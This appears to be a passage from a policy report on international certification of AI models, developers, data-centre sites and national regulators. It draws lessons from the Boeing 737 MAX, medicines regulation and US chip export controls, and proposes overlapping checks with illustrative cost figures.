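Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes the United States and China as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails or should be left largely to the market. At a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), though he acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. The American position seems unlikely to allow an international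 body to certify American models or companies, but it would allow the United States to run its own tests and share some of the results.

China supports international rules in principle. At a conference in July, President Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, and Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships there with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South. China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. Shared standards fit best with certifying management systems or national regulators, neither of which requires China to let foreign evaluators examine a model's weights. Supporting common rules is much easier than admitting inspectors, so Beijing's statements don't show that it would accept a more intrusive certificate.

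The partnerships would also weaken the penalty in the detection condition. If the 21 signatories of the September call refused to buy uncertified models, Chinese developers could still sell them elsewhere.

During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the Chinese and US governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They had just held a first round of talks, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, and scheduled another for November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match almost word for word except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". In both, the stated purpose of the dialogue is to exchange views. Wu (2026),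 in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though some experts thought the steps were important.

An incident channel is closest to a certificate for states, because each government decides what to tell the other, but it could still be useful in an emergency. If one of A's agents broke into Y's power grid, X would have a strong reason to explain quickly that it had not ordered an attack. Y could then ask for evidence, such as the agent's trace, and might accept far more limited access than a routine inspection would need.

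After the November meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed that no major military operation should go ahead without a human involved. The Chinese account in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, includes Xi's general appeal to keep AI under human control but does not mention this agreement.

None of the four certificates could confirm that either state was keeping a promise not to let a machine start a war. Evaluators would have to examine how each army gives orders, which is among the most dangerous things to show a rival. Both states may keep the promise anyway, because their generals have their own reasons to want humans to make that decision.

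One precedent is the 2024 affirmation by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The first official talks on AI were held in Geneva that May, but that channel did not continue under the next American administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*. A certifying body would need agreements that last longer than one presidency, since it has to train evaluators, build records and renew its certificates. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are their main unresolved issue.

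## Schemes that certify several things at once

Aviation and medicines regulators certify products, companies and sites, and foreign regulators then decide how much of that work to accept. Both industries have found that several approvals can protect people less than expected, because they often rest on the same evidence.

### Aircraft designs, manufacturers and workshops

An aviation regulator such as the American FAA approves the design of a new airliner with a type certificate. The manufacturer also needs a production certificate, which confirms that its quality system can ensure the aircraft it builds match the design. Each finished aircraft then gets its own certificate, and the workshops that repair it need approval for their staff, equipment and procedures.

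| Approval | A fault it should catch | Why the other approvals could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | One broken sensor can make the aircraft dive. | A perfect factory would build the fault into every aircraft. |
| Manufacturer | Workers leave out the bolts that hold a panel in place. | The approved drawings show the bolts. |
| Workshop | A technician sets a repaired sensor to the wrong angle. | The aircraft was sound when it left the factory. |

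All three faults have occurred on the Boeing 737 MAX. The missing bolts were discovered after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft in flight in January 2024. The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft for inspection and stopped Boeing from expanding production, so a fault in one aircraft led to checks on the fleet and the manufacturer.

A design fault can also create work for maintenance workshops. After a report of hidden failures in the lightning protection on some Boeing 777s, the FAA (2024) told operators to inspect the parts, in most cases within 90 days, and to repeat the inspection at least once a year.

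For AI, the design approval corresponds to a certificate for model M, and the production certificate corresponds to a certificate for developer A. The certificate for each aircraft is closest to a fingerprint check on each running copy of M.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017. A MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia less than five months later, killing all 346 people on board the two planes. The certificate amended an approval from 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth model derived from that design, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

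Boeing's own employees did much of the work behind the certificate. US law lets the FAA authorise a unit inside a manufacturer, whose members work for the company but approve parts of the design on the FAA's behalf. The FAA handed more approvals to Boeing's unit as the project went on, eventually including the safety assessment of the flight controls. Those controls included MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA engineers did not learn the extent of the change.

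MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The sensor on the aircraft that crashed in Indonesia had come from a Florida workshop that had probably set it wrongly. That mistake was dangerous mainly because MCAS did not check the sensor against the aircraft's second one.

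The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the crashes on Boeing's engineering assumptions and secrecy, and on the FAA being too close to the company it supervised. Democratic staff wrote the report, but an international review commissioned by the FAA itself also found that the agency knew too little about MCAS. Regulators from China, the EU, Japan and several other countries took part in that review. Boeing and the FAA said the certification had followed the rules. If they were right, the rules were inadequate, and checking compliance more strictly would not have prevented the crashes.

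Foreign regulators had mostly reviewed the FAA's findings instead of repeating the work, and the FAA had relied on Boeing. Suppose each of three regulators has a 50% chance of finding a flaw with its own tests. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 12.5%. If two of them only read the first one's report, that chance stays close to 50%.

Other regulators quickly stopped relying on the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX after one crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. China and Indonesia grounded the aircraft on 11 March, and Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU followed on 12 March, while the FAA was still saying that it had no basis for a grounding. Canada acted on 13 March and the United States a few hours later, after satellite data and evidence from the wreckage had linked the crash to an earlier one off Indonesia.

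China was in a trade dispute with the United States at the time, so its motives may have been mixed, but it was right about the aircraft. It could act within a day because its agreement with the United States let it ground aircraft in its own territory. Country Y would likewise need to be free to stop accepting a certificate for M without waiting for country X or the international body to agree.

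The European regulator then refused to leave approval of Boeing's repairs to the FAA. It reviewed the flight controls itself, including parts unconnected with MCAS, and ran its own test flights. The FAA cleared the aircraft on 18 November 2020, and the EU followed 70 days later. China waited until December 2021, and its airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023. Canada and the EU also let pilots switch off a distracting alarm, which the FAA had not allowed.

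None of these regulators gave up recognition altogether, which would have meant repeating the whole examination of every American aircraft. The Europeans said they would examine the most safety-critical parts of new American designs more closely and continue to accept much of the rest. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in December 2020, but delegation continues. The FAA's 777 order, for example, lets Boeing's authorised unit approve alternative repairs if they meet the standards on which the aircraft's certificate is based.

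### Medicines, factories and regulators

A company that wants to sell a medicine gives the regulator its trial results and a description of how and where it makes the medicine. The approval covers the medicine as made at the named factories, so the company needs further permission to move production to another site. Inspectors visit the factories to check the equipment, cleanliness and records, and the manufacturer tests each batch before selling it.

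In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, had got past all of these checks. Patients were reacting badly to the drug, and investigators linked it to dozens of deaths. Somebody in the Chinese supply chain had mixed a cheap substance into the raw material, and the standard purity tests could not distinguish the two. The FDA had approved the product without inspecting the Chinese plant that supplied the ingredient, because it had confused the plant with another of a similar name. Even an inspection might have missed the fraud, which probably took place further up the supply chain.

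The World Health Organization (WHO) assesses the regulators themselves. It uses more than 250 indicators to rate each regulator from one to four, where three means a stable, well-functioning system. A regulator that wants others to rely on its work can then apply to become a "WHO-Listed Authority", and the WHO also examines how it performs in practice. Switzerland, South Korea and Singapore were the first to qualify, in October 2023. A listing can cover only some kinds of product.

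When the WHO decides whether UN agencies may buy a vaccine, it reviews the trial data, tests samples, inspects the factory and requires the responsible national regulator to be working properly. If the WHO found that a regulator no longer met this requirement, every vaccine that regulator supervises would be in doubt, including ones that had passed all their own tests.

Medicines regulators distinguish recognition, in which one regulator accepts another's decision, from reliance, in which it uses the other's work but decides for itself. Since 2024, Britain has had a fast procedure for medicines already approved by certain foreign regulators, with a target of 60 days for the simpler cases. The United States and the EU accept each other's factory inspections for most human medicines but still approve the products separately. The FDA assessed each EU member state's inspectorate before accepting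 its inspections.

Reliance suits Y better than recognition, because Y could accept an inspector's count of the chips at site S and still decide for itself whether to admit M. But the examples above involve friendly governments. The United States has no such agreement with China, and the FDA sends its own inspectors to Chinese factories. China lets them in because its manufacturers want to sell to Americans. This is some evidence that a rival will accept intrusive inspections in return for access to a market, but a medicine factory holds far fewer military secrets than S.

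### American chip rules as a kind of certification

AI has come closest to such a combination in US export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who may buy advanced American chips. In October 2024 it created an authorisation that let approved data centres in certain countries import chips without a separate licence for each shipment.

Under BIS's October 2024 rule, an operator applying for authorisation had to describe its security, staff access, suppliers and network, and normally list its current and potential customers. It also had to agree to visits by American inspectors, and its government had to give the United States assurances about safe use of the chips. Officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State judged the application. BIS expected only about ten applications. Every six months, an authorised operator would report its stock of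 chips, their uses and its customers. BIS could suspend or revoke the authorisation.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended this scheme to countries, companies and models. It put 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, in a group whose companies could generally buy chips without a licence. The existing near-ban remained for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Most other countries could each import computing power equivalent to up to about 50,000 H100 chips between 2025 and 2027. A country's limit could double if its government gave satisfactory security assurances.

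Approved companies could have far more. A company with "national" approval could own the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2025, enough to fill S, and 320,000 by 2027. BIS chose these limits to keep such clusters about a year behind the ones needed for the most advanced models. Companies from the partner countries could apply for "universal" approval to build data centres in most of the world, but could put no more than 7% of their computing power in any one country outside the partner group. If one company owned the chips at a site and another operated them, both needed approval.

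The rule also required a licence to send abroad the weights of any unpublished model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies from partner countries could store such weights in most places if they met security conditions concerning theft and diversion. Models less capable than the best openly published one were exempt, so the threshold would have risen automatically as open models improved. BIS did not require anyone to test whether a model was dangerous.

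| Rule | Country | Company | Site | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre authorisation (October 2024) | Host government gives assurances | Officials check customers, business ties and compliance record | Security plan, visits and half-yearly reports | Not covered |
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Three groups, with chip limits for the middle one | "Universal" or "national" approval | Security conditions and a list of approved addresses | Licence to export weights above 10²⁶ operations |
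| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | Licences for five more countries | Depends on where the customer has its headquarters | Limit on computing power for Chinese and certain other customers | Controls on weights removed |

The Diffusion Rule never took full effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and American allies. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents companies that wanted to sell the chips, had objected that the quotas covered mainstream products regardless of their use or the size of the cluster (SIA, 2025).

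According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, guidance from May 2026 confirmed that exporters still need a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the company will use them elsewhere. However, the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese developer could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not have bought.

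The November 2026 rule narrows that gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will supply companies from China or other embargoed countries with more computing power than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. That many chips could perform roughly 10²⁵ operations in a year at 40% utilisation. Linked data centres count as one, according to Morrison Foerster, and sites that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. A customer could still stay under the threshold by splitting its rentals between unconnected operators.

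The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts American companies there if the exporters report the shipments. It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter (Gayed, 2026), reports that the rule also removed the data-centre authorisation. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule.

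None of this was certification in the strict sense, because the officials who judged the applicants worked for a government with a large stake in the result. A separate rule from January 2026 comes closer, because it requires an outside laboratory to examine every shipment of certain chips before they leave the United States for China (Federal Register (2026)). The laboratory's finding gives no assurance about what the buyer will do with the chips.

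### Why rivals would need different terms

The United States could impose the Diffusion Rule without negotiating because other countries wanted its chips. A data centre operator in Brazil might accept American inspectors in return for 100,000 chips. The United States did not offer China that bargain because the rule was meant to keep the chips and the strongest models out of China.

One test for joining the partner group was whether a country's companies would use AI to advance the shared interests of the United States and its allies. No rival could pass that test, however safe its laboratories were. The scheme also gave foreigners no right to inspect American data centres, so Y could not use it to learn anything about an American developer.

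A scheme between rivals would need a standard that both could meet, and inspections in both countries. It would also have to be harder to abandon than the BIS rule, which BIS lawfully, and perhaps sensibly, dropped four months after publishing it. X would be reluctant to open S to inspectors if Y could withdraw that easily. Each country should be free to stop accepting a particular certificate immediately, as China did with the 737 MAX, but should have to give perhaps a year's notice before leaving the scheme.

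Under the American rules, one government can impose a penalty by itself. An international body could only suspend a certificate, and its member states would have to decide in advance what A or X would lose.

### One design for A, M, S and X

A workable combination would give each task to the people whose access X could most easily tolerate. International inspectors would count the chips at S and measure how heavily A used them. A joint team would test M on a sealed computer at A's offices. X's own regulator would carry out the full audit of A, which exposes the most secrets. International evaluators would watch parts of that audit and repeat a sample they chose themselves. The international body would also assess the regulator every year.

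Trager and colleagues favour leaving companies to national regulators, partly because regulators can respond quickly to a violation. The 737 MAX case shows the danger of leaving everything to them. If the regulator used A's test results, the international team would have to run its own tests of M, and each report should state which findings came from A, which from the regulator and which from the evaluators.

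A problem with one certificate should start a specific check of another:

| What somebody finds | Certificate suspended | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| M has a dangerous skill that earlier tests missed, or its fingerprint has changed without notice | M | Auditors examine why A missed or failed to report it. Testers check A's related models. |
| S has used more computing power than A's records explain | S, if A can't explain the gap within a week | Auditors compare A's full list of models with its training logs. Testers examine any new model. |
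| A has hidden a model or overruled its safety staff | A | Testers re-examine all of A's current models. Evaluators ask whether X's regulator knew. |
| X's regulator has ignored or concealed a violation | X | International evaluators repeat the audit of A and any test of M that relied on the regulator. |
| Satellites show a large data centre that X never declared | X, if it refuses a visit | Inspectors count the chips there and look for transfers from S. |

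For example, S can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. Suppose A's records account for 6 × 10²⁶ in training and 5 × 10²⁶ in serving customers. The remaining 2 × 10²⁶ could have gone to two secret training runs of 10²⁶ each, or it might reflect a harmless error in the estimate of how busy the chips were. The inspectors at S can't tell which, but auditors with A's logs could look for a missing model. If they found one, the testers could find out what it could do.

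Without the count at S, the auditors would have had no reason to look. The checks also work in the other direction. If testers found that M was far more capable than its declared training could explain, inspectors should ask whether A had trained it somewhere else. A might simply have found a better method, so the result would not justify an accusation.

### The price of overlapping checks

The labour is affordable. The figures below are illustrative and assume five-person teams, one developer with eight releases a year and one large site.

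| Work in a year | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Screening eight releases of M and fully testing two | 420 |
| One 90-day audit of A | 450 |
| Two resident inspectors at S | 730 |
| One two-week assessment of X's regulator | 70 |
| Repeating a fifth of the audit of A | 90 |
| Three triggered checks, 20 days each | 300 |
| Total | 2,060 |

The last two items before the total are extra work caused by the overlap. They add 390 person-days, or about 23%, to the 1,670 that the four certificates would need separately. At $2,000 a day, the whole programme would cost about $4 million a year. Delay might cost A more, especially if a triggered check held up a release.

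False alarms are a more serious problem. If each of the four certificates had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one would be 34%. Suspending all four certificates after any alarm would punish an honest A about once every three years. Under the rules in the table, an alarm suspends only the certificate it concerns, and the others stay valid unless their own checks find a problem.

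Combining the results also reveals more than any single result does, since M's training compute and test scores together show how efficient A's methods are. The teams should therefore work separately and share only requests for checks and the minimum underlying data needed to carry them out. This would slow some investigations, and the people handling the requests would still see more of A's business than anyone else outside X.
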